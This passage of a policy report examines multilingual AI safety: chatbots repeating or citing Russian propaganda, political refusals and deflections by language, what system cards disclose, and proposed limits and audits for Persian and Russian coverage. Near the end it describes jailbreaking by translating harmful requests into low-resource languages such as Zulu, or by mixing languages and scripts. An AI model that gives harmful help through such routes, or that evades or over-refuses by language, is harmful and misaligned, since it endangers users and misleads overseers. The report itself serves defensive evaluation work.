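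The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that some questions were neutral and others were biased or manipulative. The models had no web search, so they relied on what they had learned in training. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each answer from 1, for repeating Russian talking points, to 5, for a balanced response. Disinformation experts from Propastop, an Estonian blog about propaganda, validated the grading.

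Anthropic's models did best, led by Claude Fable 5 with an overall score of 95.2. All four Mistral models scored below 40%, and at least 12 of their answers referred to sanctioned sources such as Russia Today or Sputnik. A Claude model graded the answers and may have favoured those similar to its own. The experts' check makes this less of a concern, but it would be useful to test for this bias by having another company's model grade the answers.

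According to BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report on the study, the best models gave similar answers in all three languages, while weaker models' scores varied by as much as 15%. Cheaper and open models did considerably worse in Russian. This matters in Estonia because, as one of the researchers points out, many institutions there can use only open models.

Biased questions also greatly raised the chance of a propaganda-style answer, in some cases nearly doubling it. A test with only neutral questions would therefore make the weaker models look safer than they are. However, a user who asks neutral questions will see less propaganda than the scores suggest.

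The propaganda test is one of six on *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, the Institute of the Estonian Language's public leaderboard for language models. A model's overall score is a simple average of its scores on the tests it has taken, which include idioms and general knowledge. A model can therefore rank well overall and still repeat propaganda, but the institute also publishes the score for each test.

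### What chatbots cite when they search

Chatbots that search the web can draw on state sources even if the underlying model would reject those sources' claims. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) summarises a study of this by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. Over ten weeks, the centre's researchers asked Claude, Gemini, Google AI and OpenAI's search service 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English about Latvia's October 2026 elections. They collected 18,263 answers, about 28 per question in each language from each service.

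The table shows the share of answers that cited at least one source linked to a hostile state:

| Language of the question | Owned or influenced by a hostile state | Directly owned by a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |

The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers classified sources. The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that they judged to follow Kremlin narratives. The rate in Russian was still almost three times the English rate when they counted only state-owned sources.

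Gemini cited sources linked to hostile states in 57.5% of its Russian answers, compared with 41.4% for Claude, 20% for Google AI and 16.8% for OpenAI's service. Shortly before the elections, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti. This suggests that its search or filtering system changed, and that companies can reduce the problem without retraining their models.

Claude's high rate is consistent with its first place in the Estonian test because the two studies measured different things. A model can recognise a Kremlin claim when asked about it and still cite a Russian government website for an ordinary fact. For example, Claude used Russia's Central Election Commission as a source when explaining how Latvian elections work. The answers to factual questions that the researchers could check were mostly accurate.

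The citations may do the most harm by making state outlets look trustworthy. Only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. State-linked sources also appeared most often on the subjects where they matter most, such as history, language policy and minority rights. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, up to 80% of the answers cited such sources.

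A similar study of Sweden's elections found state-linked sources in 20.9% of Russian answers, 0.1% of Swedish ones, and less than 1% of those in Arabic and Somali. The problem therefore isn't common to all minority languages, and the results are consistent with it coming from the sources available in Russian. They don't show what would happen in Persian, where Iran's state media publish a great deal, but so do opposition and foreign broadcasters.

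Other audits used smaller sets of questions or different languages:

- **Facts about the war.** A researcher writing in the Kyiv Independent asked six models about seven well-documented facts in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Yandex's assistant Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86% of cases. With only seven questions, one answer changes a model's rate in a language by 14 percentage points.
- **Western European languages.** ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and questions biased in Russia's favour made such citations more likely. The problem is therefore not confined to Russian.
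- **Repeated falsehoods.** Desmarais reports that in April 2026 the rating company NewsGuard found Mistral's Le Chat repeating false claims about Russia, Iran and China 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French. These figures say nothing about how it answers in Russian or Persian.

The closest comparison between Persian and English is still the Anti-Defamation League's small test, which measured prejudice more than Iranian state propaganda.

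### Planted articles or missing information

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat Russian claims. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) attributes this to the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. In its audit, ten leading AI tools repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. In this theory, Russia floods the web with articles so that models will learn from them or find them in searches, a practice known as "LLM grooming".

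*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found little evidence of this in a small test. It suggests that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites when there is little credible information on a subject. The NATO centre's results also suggest that the network does not play a large role, since it accounted for only 1% of references to hostile sources. The services cited Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and Russian state foundations much more often than the network.

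These findings can all be true. Sadeghi and Blachez tested models on claims the network published, but a model may have learned the same claims from Sputnik or Russian officials. The NATO centre counted visible citations and did not fully investigate training data, so the network could still have influenced what models learned.

A lack of credible information can't explain everything either. Claude took information about elections from Russia's Central Election Commission even though Latvian official sources had it too, so the search system selected a poor source when a better one existed. More reliable pages in Russian would help with some questions, and better source selection would help with others.

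Models can also take different sides in different languages even when no one has planted articles. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues and found 30 cases in which changing the language changed a model's stance, with the stance reversing in more than a third of them. The paper suggests that a model relies more on documents in the language of the question. Documents about a dispute over Aegean islands, for instance, may more often support Turkey if they are in Turkish and Greece if they are in Greek.

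### Political questions that go unanswered

A chatbot can also favour a government by refusing to answer. The best comparison of political refusals by language that includes Russian is still *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, from April 2025. It found that the Russian chatbots refused most often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese, and Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic. Gemini's consumer version refused most overall because of its safety filters, especially when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

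A Russian speaker therefore seemed to lose more political information by choosing a Russian chatbot than by asking an American one in Russian. But those results are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

Refusal rates can also miss evasive answers. Liu and colleagues repeated part of their political-request test in Chinese with four Chinese models. Switching a request's country to China increased explicit refusals much less in Chinese than in English. But the models deflected in 23% of their Chinese answers, compared with 2% of their English ones, for example by sending the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Counting only explicit refusals would make these models look more open in Chinese than they are.

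The same could easily happen in Persian, given the indirect refusals that Vij and colleagues found. A study of political refusals in Persian would need native speakers to separate full answers, deflections and refusals, and would need to check whether the full answers are accurate. Cook, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, cites an Estonian intelligence report which found that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonia's security and added Chinese propaganda.

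Other unanswered questions have nothing to do with censorship. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) asked seven open models whether they agreed with political statements, and counted the irrelevant answers that it could not score:

| | English | Highest rate in any language |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 29.3% (Russian) |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.7% | 24.8% (Persian) |

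English had the lowest rates for every model, at no more than 1.8%, and Persian was the most difficult language overall. The paper suggests that the models had less training data in some languages. If so, a researcher who counted these answers as refusals would mistake the models' failure to follow instructions in Persian for political censorship.

### Have weak refusals helped state operators?

Russian and Iranian operators may benefit from weaker refusals in their own languages. Some models give harmful answers more often in Russian or Persian than in English, and the operators in the two OpenAI cases wrote their prompts in those languages. But people usually write in the language they know best, so the operators' choice of language doesn't show that they were trying to get around refusals. It also doesn't show that English prompts would have failed.

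Better evidence would have to show that an operator got help in Russian or Persian that the same model refuses when asked for the same output in English, and that this difference holds up over repeated attempts. It would also have to show that the operator used the result in a campaign and had no equally good alternative.

None of the cases described here includes such a comparison. The clearest reported refusal does not involve Russian or Persian speakers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. This suggests refusals can stop an explicit plan, but operators can still ask for help with smaller, less obvious tasks.

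The Burke Institute case is evidence against language being the main weakness. Most of the requests were for promotional posts, which models routinely write for ordinary customers, so a model that refused equally well in every language would probably have written most of them. The output was also mostly in English, where output classifiers usually work best, so poor coverage of Russian can't explain why the finished posts looked harmless. The same applies to the English comments in the STORM-2035 case.

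Weak refusals could matter more for explicit requests, such as a plan to smear a named politician, and for propaganda written in Russian or Persian, where both the model and the output classifier would have to recognise the harm in that language. But an operator could still switch to a local chatbot or to an open model with its refusals removed, so better refusals in ChatGPT or Claude would make the work less convenient but might not prevent it.

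The claim therefore remains unproven, and it is probably wrong for the kind of posts in these two cases. OpenAI and Anthropic could test it with the prompts they already have from banned accounts. They could translate each prompt into English, keep the requested output language the same, run both versions many times on the model the operators used, and have people compare the answers.

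## What laboratories disclose about language data, testing and staff

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. System cards are a good place to look for the languages a company tests in. To learn about training data and staff, outsiders also rely on brief public statements, job postings and research papers.

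Companies don't publish every test they run, so a company may work on Persian without mentioning it in a document. But a company that lists Russian among its test languages may have tested only simple requests in formal Russian.

### Language results in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, covers Russian but not Persian. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card, Anthropic compared answers in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian and found minimal differences. Overall, 97.84% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused 0.06% of harmless requests.

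A minimal difference in the rate of harmless answers can be a large relative difference in the rate of harmful ones. The overall harmless rate of 97.84% means that 2.16% of answers were harmful. If the harmless rate in Russian were 96%, less than two points lower, the model would give harmful answers in Russian almost twice as often as it does overall.

Averages can also hide a weakness in one kind of request. Mythos Preview had a high overall score but failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal drugs. Comparing languages only by their average scores across all kinds of harm could hide a similar weakness in Russian.

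In their 2025 survey, Yong and colleagues recommend publishing the result for a model's worst language as well as its average. In the XSafety results they cite as an example, ChatGPT had the highest average of the four models, with 85.6% harmless answers, but it scored lower in Bengali than PaLM 2 did in any language.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model rarely over-refused but did worse than the older Claude Opus 5 in longer conversations about influence operations and surveillance. The executive summary doesn't break these results down by language, so it doesn't show whether the decline was the same in Russian as in English.

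The table compares these two cards with Meta's report on Llama 3, whose language coverage Yong and colleagues also discuss.

| Document | Languages with safety results | Russian | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview card, as summarised in *Section 8* | Seven | Minimal difference from the other languages | Not tested in this comparison |
| Claude Opus 5.5 card, executive summary | No breakdown | No separate figure | No separate figure |
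| Llama 3 report | Eight | Not included | Not included |

The gaps in the Llama 3 report matter because Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers in both languages when Neuwinger and colleagues tested it, and more often in Persian.

Refusals and classifiers also need separate results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A refusal rate for the model alone would not show how often Fable's additional safeguards stop a harmful request in Persian or block a harmless one.

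Anthropic also publishes figures on general ability in other languages. *Multilingual support* lists each of several models' scores as a percentage of its English score. In Yoruba, these range from 87.0% to 98.5%. Anthropic has described the test as a set of English exam questions that professional translators put into 14 other languages.

The scores exclude questions that safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, together at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score. Since these are exam questions, the blocked ones are probably false alarms. Anthropic could therefore publish a rough false alarm rate for each language from the same test by counting blocked questions separately from unanswered ones.

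More companies support many languages than report safety work in them. Yong and colleagues looked at top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Of the 24 that had a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described both safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) in more than one language. The count dates from May 2025, and some of the other companies may have done this work without reporting it.

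### Where the safety data comes from

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, lists three broad sources of training data for GPT-5.2: public information from the internet, information from partner organisations, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. It doesn't separate safety examples from other data or give the trainers' languages, so readers can't tell whether any Persian refusal examples came from Persian speakers, a translation program or another model.

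Anthropic's descriptions of training seem to change little between releases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section of the new system card and those of earlier cards.

Research teams often give more detail about their data. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, report that machine translations of English sources make up 77% of PolyGuard's training data. For DuoGuard, 81.4% of the examples its developers started from were in English. A company could publish percentages like these without releasing the examples.

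Data described as "translated" can vary widely in quality. LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety test, reports errors in 71% of its initial Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. After a language model adapted the text and people corrected it, the rates fell to 12% and 3%. A company that trains on translated data would therefore need to disclose how people checked the translations as well as how many it used.

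Translation can also change which subjects a test covers. SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, reports that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers. SafetyBench used Baidu's translator instead, but still dropped the whole "Sensitive Topics" category from the English version because the right answers to political questions differed between the languages. A translated Persian or Russian dataset could lose the same kind of questions, where national differences matter most.

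A dataset written by native speakers can still overrepresent one country. AraSafe, an Arabic safety test, collected prompts from 110 native speakers in eight countries, but about two thirds of them came from Egypt. Similarly, a Persian dataset written only in Tehran would underrepresent speakers in Afghanistan, and a Russian one written only in Moscow would underrepresent speakers in Kazakhstan.

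Label quality matters too. Mustafa and Wu describe hate speech tests in which the best classifier scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India with little data, and 0.81 in English. The Bodo annotators agreed much more often than the English ones. Better labels may have helped, but the Bodo items were also the easiest, so the comparison doesn't show that careful labelling can fully make up for a lack of data.

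### Staff who read the language

If a company advertises for a threat investigator who reads Persian, readers can infer that it wanted this skill at the time, but not whether it hired anyone or already had such staff.

A job notice for one type of role is poor evidence about other roles, because the work differs. An investigator who reads Persian can help find an influence operation after it has started. Someone who writes or labels Persian refusal examples can change how the model answers every Persian speaker. A policy specialist may decide what counts as harmful in Iran without reading any user conversations.

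The same caution applies to other public evidence about staff:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A job notice that requires Russian, Persian or Mandarin | The company was looking for someone with that skill | Whether it hired anyone, and how much they use the language |
| A threat report that describes prompts in Persian | Investigators could read the prompts or translate them | How many similar accounts they missed |
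| An outside red-team network with Russian-speaking members | The company can ask them for help | Whether they tested a particular model, and for how long |
| A statement that people review flagged accounts | Human review exists | Which languages the reviewers read |

A lack of job notices proves even less. Companies can use existing staff, hire through personal contacts or pay an agency whose employees aren't listed on the company's website. They can also remove a notice once they fill the job.

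The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media companies to disclose more about their reviewers. The largest platforms must publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, those moderators' qualifications and language skills, and accuracy figures for automated moderation in each language. Russian and Persian are not official EU languages, so the rule doesn't require figures for either, even though many people in Latvia and Estonia speak Russian.

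A reviewer also needs to know how people use a phrase. In January 2023, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned Meta's removal of a Facebook post containing the Persian slogan *marg bar Khamenei*. It literally means "death to Khamenei", but Iranian protesters use it to mean something closer to "down with Khamenei". A classifier trained on literal translations could easily make the same mistake.

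Companies may also employ speakers of a language without asking them to build tests in it. Mustafa and Wu note that commercial moderation work often goes to regions whose languages have the fewest safety tests. The number of Persian-speaking moderators would therefore be a poor measure of how well a company tests its models in Persian.

### What the research surveys count

Published research could help companies fill these gaps, but most of it is about English. Yong and colleagues found nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, all from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. They removed the 28% that were unrelated to language model safety, leaving a little over 200.

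English-only papers outnumbered multilingual and non-English ones by five papers in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Other languages mostly appeared in papers that compared many at once, which left little room to examine any one of them. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

The search probably missed some relevant work, since a paper on hate speech or propaganda may not use the word "safety". It also ended before most of the Persian and Russian tests came out. The Persian benchmarks by Pourbahman et al. and Mirbagheri et al., for example, are from 2025.

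Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and ten test general ability. Neither survey provides a straightforward count for Russian or Persian:

| | Yong and colleagues | Mustafa and Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Papers from one group of conferences and workshops | Benchmarks from several conferences, preprint sites and reports |
| Number of Russian items | Not given in the text | Not given |
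| Number of Persian items | Not given in the text | Not given |
| Other relevant information | The team released its language labels for each paper | None of the seven benchmarks in a single non-English language is in Russian or Persian |

Russian appears in some of the multilingual benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, including PolyGuard and RTP-LX. But their list leaves out Goloburda and colleagues' Kazakh-Russian test and both Persian benchmarks from Sharif University. Mustafa and Wu's finding that Central Asia is largely absent from safety testing is therefore partly due to their choice of benchmarks.

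How Mustafa and Wu selected benchmarks also affects their comparison of safety with general ability. Nine of the ten ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. They conclude that collecting native data in these languages is more established in ability testing. But they chose the ability benchmarks as examples of good or relevant methods, so the ten may not be typical.

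Their findings about individual design choices are more useful. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages. Seven did not address false alarms or over-refusal, and only five measured them systematically. In one of those five, filters designed to block unusual text stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions.

Mustafa and Wu also scored the benchmarks on nine qualities, such as native data and community involvement, but these scores are rough. The second author independently scored 12 of the benchmarks, and the two authors' scores matched only 51% of the time. They agreed even less often on whether the data came from native speakers. They settled the disagreements and clarified the scoring rules, but the second author did not score the other 25 benchmarks.

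### Concentrating on a few languages

Companies have good reasons to concentrate their safety work on a few languages. Collecting native data takes a lot of organising. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 hate speech examples in 15 African languages, involved more than 20 institutions and needed outside funding. Spreading the same effort over 50 languages could produce datasets too small and poorly labelled to be useful.

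Safety training also carries over between languages. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment, English-only refusal training removed most harmful answers in the other 11 European languages. Joshi and colleagues found that adding training languages beyond the first four hardly improved a classifier's average score. If another thousand English examples protect Persian speakers almost as well as a thousand Persian ones, a company may reasonably choose the English ones because they are cheaper.

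Pay for translators is probably not the main obstacle, at least for a large company. Professionals earned $19 to $54 an hour for adapting the text of RTP-LX into 28 languages. If a Persian translator earned the same and adapted ten requests an hour, 1,000 requests would take 100 hours and cost $1,900 to $5,400. Grading the answers costs more, particularly if people repeat it for every new model.

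Many people can translate a phishing message into Persian, but far fewer can judge whether a Persian answer gives useful help with a biological weapon. Even in the government institutes' joint test, which did not cover such weapons, one person labelled all 496 Persian answers. A company may have to choose between one expert review in Persian and several in languages with more users.

The main argument against concentrating on a few languages is that protection in one language does not always carry over to another. In RabakBench, a safety test built for Singapore, the classifier WildGuard scored an F1 of 0.79 in Singlish, the local form of English, and 0.02 in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 0.67 in Singlish and less than 0.01 in Chinese, although Chinese has far more text online than most languages. A company that tested only in Singlish would have missed both failures, even though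 people in Singapore use all three languages on the same platforms.

Other developers can extend open models to languages that the original company never tested. Yong and colleagues point out that Llama 3 was adapted for Indonesian, which was not among the eight languages in Meta's red-teaming results. Meta may not have planned to support Indonesian users, but its choice of test languages still affected them.

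Concentrating on a few languages is therefore much easier to justify in training than in testing. A company can train mainly in English and a few other languages and rely on some of the protection carrying over to Persian, but it still needs Persian test results to know how much carried over.

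## What language coverage would be adequate

Unless someone decides in advance what result is good enough, a company can publish an 11% miss rate in Persian as a success while a critic calls it a failure. Companies could set the standard in at least four ways, which require very different amounts of work.

### Four standards

The most demanding standard is equal protection in every language a company supports. The argument for it is that if a company offers its chatbot in Persian, fairness entitles Persian speakers to the same protection as English speakers from dangerous advice and needless refusals. However, the company could avoid this obligation by leaving Persian off its list of supported languages, even if the model continues to answer in Persian. Protection equal to that in English would also be inadequate if the English protection were poor.

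A floor would instead put the same limit on harmful answers in every language the model can use. Instructions for a weapon are as dangerous in Tajik as in English, so there is no good reason to allow more of them in Tajik. The better models would probably meet a modest floor in Russian and Persian. It is less clear that they would meet it in Tajik, where the model Ivanova tested rarely refused harmful requests. But a floor that models can meet in Tajik may be too lenient for Persian, where a company could do much better.

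A company that sets tiers by risk tests most thoroughly in the languages where failures would affect the most people or help the most dangerous users. This makes good use of scarce experts, but someone has to decide which tier each language belongs in.

The least demanding standard is to rely on protection carrying over from English and a few other languages, and to check samples elsewhere. Krasnodębska and colleagues' results with English-only refusal training support this approach. Zhang and colleagues found that results in some languages help predict results in another. When they left a language out of their analysis and then compared a safe answer with an unsafe one in that language, their formula gave the safe answer the higher probability 87.5% of the time. A developer could use such predictions to choose which requests to check in Persian, but would still need to check them, because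 knowing which requests are riskiest doesn't tell a developer how many will fail. CREST covers Persian through Arabic training data and has no published Persian score, so it relies on transfer without the spot check.

| Standard | Persian | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Equal protection | Results as good as in English for formal, everyday and Latin-letter Persian, probably with new training data | Results as good as in English, including for requests set in Kazakhstan |
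| Minimum floor | Tests of the most dangerous requests in Iranian Persian, Dari and Tajik | Tests of the same requests, including altered spelling |
| Tiers | Full testing if threat activity counts heavily, otherwise perhaps basic testing | Full testing on almost any ranking |
| Transfer with spot checks | No Persian training data, but a sample graded by native speakers for each new model | The same, with more evidence that protection carries over |

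### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, proposed a tiered approach in its July 2026 brief. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so its tiers are not designed for ordinary fraud or propaganda.

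The Forum suggests three levels of testing:

1. Full testing in a set of high-priority languages.
2. Basic testing in additional languages.
3. A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, along with some targeted research.

To choose the high-priority languages, companies would consider the number of speakers, the presence of dangerous actors, the variety of language families and scripts, and the available data. The brief sets no numerical limits and does not assign languages to tiers.

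Russian would very probably get full testing because it has many speakers, its own script and known state operators. Persian has fewer speakers, but Iranian operators have already written prompts in it, and its script creates problems that a test in another language would miss.

The scarcity of Persian safety data could count for or against testing the language fully. The Forum lists available resources as a reason to choose a language for full testing, but also lists low-resource status as a factor in deciding how much coverage a language needs. Scarce data makes weak protection more likely and good tests harder to build. A company that prioritizes convenience could use the scarcity to justify testing less.

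For jailbreaks, the Forum recommends covering more languages than the tiers would suggest, because attackers can exploit a language that few customers use. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. If safety drops in Persian, the cause could be the model, the classifiers around it or both, and each needs a different fix. A product could score well only because its classifier makes up for a weak model, which would matter to anyone who runs the model without the classifier.

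The Forum wants these tests to measure how much an answer helps the user, as well as whether the model followed its policy. This requires a baseline, such as what a person with the same skills could achieve with a search engine, and the Forum calls for a separate one in each language. But for a Persian speaker who also reads English, a baseline limited to Persian websites would overstate how much the model helps.

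Few people have both the language fluency and the scientific expertise needed, and export control laws can limit who may see the test questions. These laws could rule out many specialists in Iran and Russia, even though they know the local laboratories and suppliers best.

The Forum cites Zhang and colleagues as evidence that safety can weaken outside English. The paper opens with that claim, and many of its GPT results support it, but 22 of its 61 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English. The Forum's wording, that safety "can degrade", is still correct, but a company that assigns tiers by data scarcity alone would misjudge some models. It should revise the tiers after testing its own model, and it shouldn't exempt English from scrutiny just because English has the most data.

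### What companies have promised

At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, India's IT minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges, one on publishing data about how people use AI and one on languages. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, companies will work with governments and local groups to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures.

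Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes the pledge's aim as making models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets, especially in the Global South. That aim is broader than safety, so a company could fulfil the pledge by testing whether its chatbot gives good farming advice in Hindi, without testing whether it refuses to write a phishing message. Persian might count as an under-represented language, but Russian probably wouldn't.

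*India’s AI Trajectory* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere as signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* gives a shorter list without Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek.

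The deadline for the pledge on usage data is the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. The Asia Group mentions no deadline for the language pledge. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, an international scheme for voluntary disclosure.

There is little public sign of results so far. At the summit, Anthropic announced work with three Indian organisations on locally relevant tests. Less than five months later, the Forum, whose six members all appear on The Asia Group's list, cited the pledge in its brief, but as recognition of a gap, not as a source of new tests. In April, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcomed the pledge in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* but warned that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly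 and to allow tests by people the companies did not choose.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter's rules on acceptable risk and safety mitigations don't mention the language of a request, and neither does its list of possible sources of risk.

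Some of the general rules could still apply to language coverage. Companies that sign must make their mitigations robust to jailbreaking, and translating a request is one way to jailbreak a model. They must also set measurable levels of risk and leave a safety margin in case people get around the mitigations. A regulator could reasonably argue that a company that tested only in English had not shown that it met either requirement, but the company could reply that the rules don't name any languages.

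The signatories of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* differ from those in New Delhi. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

### Three limits that outsiders can check

The definition below sets a minimum standard for the most dangerous requests and stricter requirements for widely used languages. The numbers are only examples, and a company or regulator would need to justify its own.

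| Limit | Example | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from English | Miss rate at most 5 percentage points higher, false alarm rate at most 3 points higher | Persian, Russian and other widely used languages |
| Ceiling for severe harms | Harmful help in response to at most 0.5% of severe requests | Every language in which the model can give useful help |
| Human review | Decisions on 95% of urgent cases within 24 hours | Persian, Russian and other widely used languages |

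**The gap from English** has to cover both misses and false alarms, since a classifier could avoid all misses in Persian by flagging every message. On PolyGuardPrompts, the larger version of HaloGuard had an average miss rate 1 point higher in ten European languages, including Russian, than in English, and a lower false alarm rate. That average would meet the limits, although Russian alone might not. Hindi would fail both limits, with a miss rate 9 points higher than in English and a false alarm rate 45 points higher. Testers can apply the same limits to a model's refusals, using its attack success and over-refusal rates.

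A fixed limit on the percentage-point gap with English is lenient when the English error rate is very low. If a classifier misses 1% in English, a 5-point limit allows it to miss 6% in Persian, six times as many. A company could also cap the rate at twice the English rate, but when rates are very low, a few answers would determine whether the cap is met.

**The ceiling** applies to the whole product, because the help that reaches the user is what matters. Severe requests would include those about weapons capable of mass killing and major cyberattacks. English has to stay under the ceiling too. Otherwise, a model like Grok in Zhang and colleagues' test would pass in Bengali only because it was worse in English. Companies should also aim well below the ceiling, as the EU code's safety margin implies, because attackers will find wordings that testers missed.

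**The time limit for human review** runs from when a classifier or user flags something to when someone who can judge the text makes a decision. The limit matters most for influence operations, which single messages rarely reveal. A short review time can be misleading if the classifier rarely flags Persian, because reviewers will have few cases and finish them quickly. A company should therefore publish the review time together with the miss rate.

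Human review costs more per case in languages with few cases. Suppose a company gets 40 urgent Persian cases a day and each takes ten minutes to review. That is less than seven hours of work, but one person can't cover weekends, holidays and sick days, so the company needs at least two or three reviewers or an agency that can supply them.

Companies should also apply the limits separately to each language's main forms, such as formal and everyday Persian. The Forum similarly recommends reporting results by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm.

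### Passing on the gap and failing on the ceiling

In this invented example, a company tests its product in each language with 5,000 harmless requests and 5,000 harmful ones, 1,000 of which are severe.

| | English | Persian | Limit for Persian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests the classifier misses | 400 of 5,000 (8%) | 550 of 5,000 (11%) | 13% | Pass |
| Harmless requests the classifier flags | 150 of 5,000 (3%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 6% | Pass |
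| Severe requests that get harmful help from the product | 4 of 1,000 (0.4%) | 22 of 1,000 (2.2%) | 0.5% | Fail |

Persian stays within the gap limit for both misses and false alarms. But users can get harmful help with 22 of the severe requests, more than four times as many as the ceiling allows. This barely changes the overall averages, since 18 additional harmful answers are less than 0.4% of the 5,000 harmful requests. A separate 5-point gap limit for severe requests would not catch the problem either, because the difference there is only 1.8 points.

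The company could lower the classifier's cut-off for severe requests in Persian. It has room for 50 more false alarms before it reaches the 6% limit. If meeting the ceiling would add more than 50, the company will have to improve the classifier or the model's refusals.

### Attackers can choose the weakest language

The strict limits for Persian won't stop an attacker who uses another language. Someone in Tehran can translate a request into Zulu, send it to the chatbot and translate the answer back. In Yong and colleagues' 2023 test, GPT-4 engaged with about half of the harmful requests in Zulu. The number of people who speak a language determines how many ordinary users a weakness in it affects, but it makes little difference to an attacker with a translation program.

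For this reason, tiers are better suited to protecting users than to stopping attackers. Most Persian speakers write in Persian because it is their language, and they won't switch to Zulu after a false alarm or dangerous advice. Full testing in Persian helps them even if it does little to stop a determined attacker.

Attackers face some practical obstacles. The model has to understand the request and write an answer that remains usable after translation, and a small error can make a technical procedure useless. But these obstacles will shrink as models improve.

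The ceiling is the better defence because it applies to every language in which a model can give useful help. A company could test all of these languages without full native-speaker testing in each one. It could machine-translate its severe test requests into every language the model handles, then pay native speakers to check the languages with the worst results and those where the translations look unreliable. For these tests, measured weakness is a better basis for choosing languages than the number of speakers.

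A product that passes in each language separately may still fail when a request mixes them. The Forum warns that attackers can switch language, script or cultural references for different parts of an attack, and suggests testing combinations of language, cultural context and the user's fluency or expertise. Testing these combinations quickly becomes expensive. Three languages, three national settings and two levels of fluency make 18 versions of every request, not counting versions that mix languages within a sentence.

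## How language coverage could be audited

Limits on harmful answers in Persian or Russian offer little assurance if only the company checks them. Auditors testing a chatbot in English, Russian and Persian need requests that are equally hard in each language, and enough of them to tell a real difference between languages from chance. They also need to examine the company's human reviewers separately, because the chatbot's answers don't show who reads flagged accounts.

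### Writing the requests

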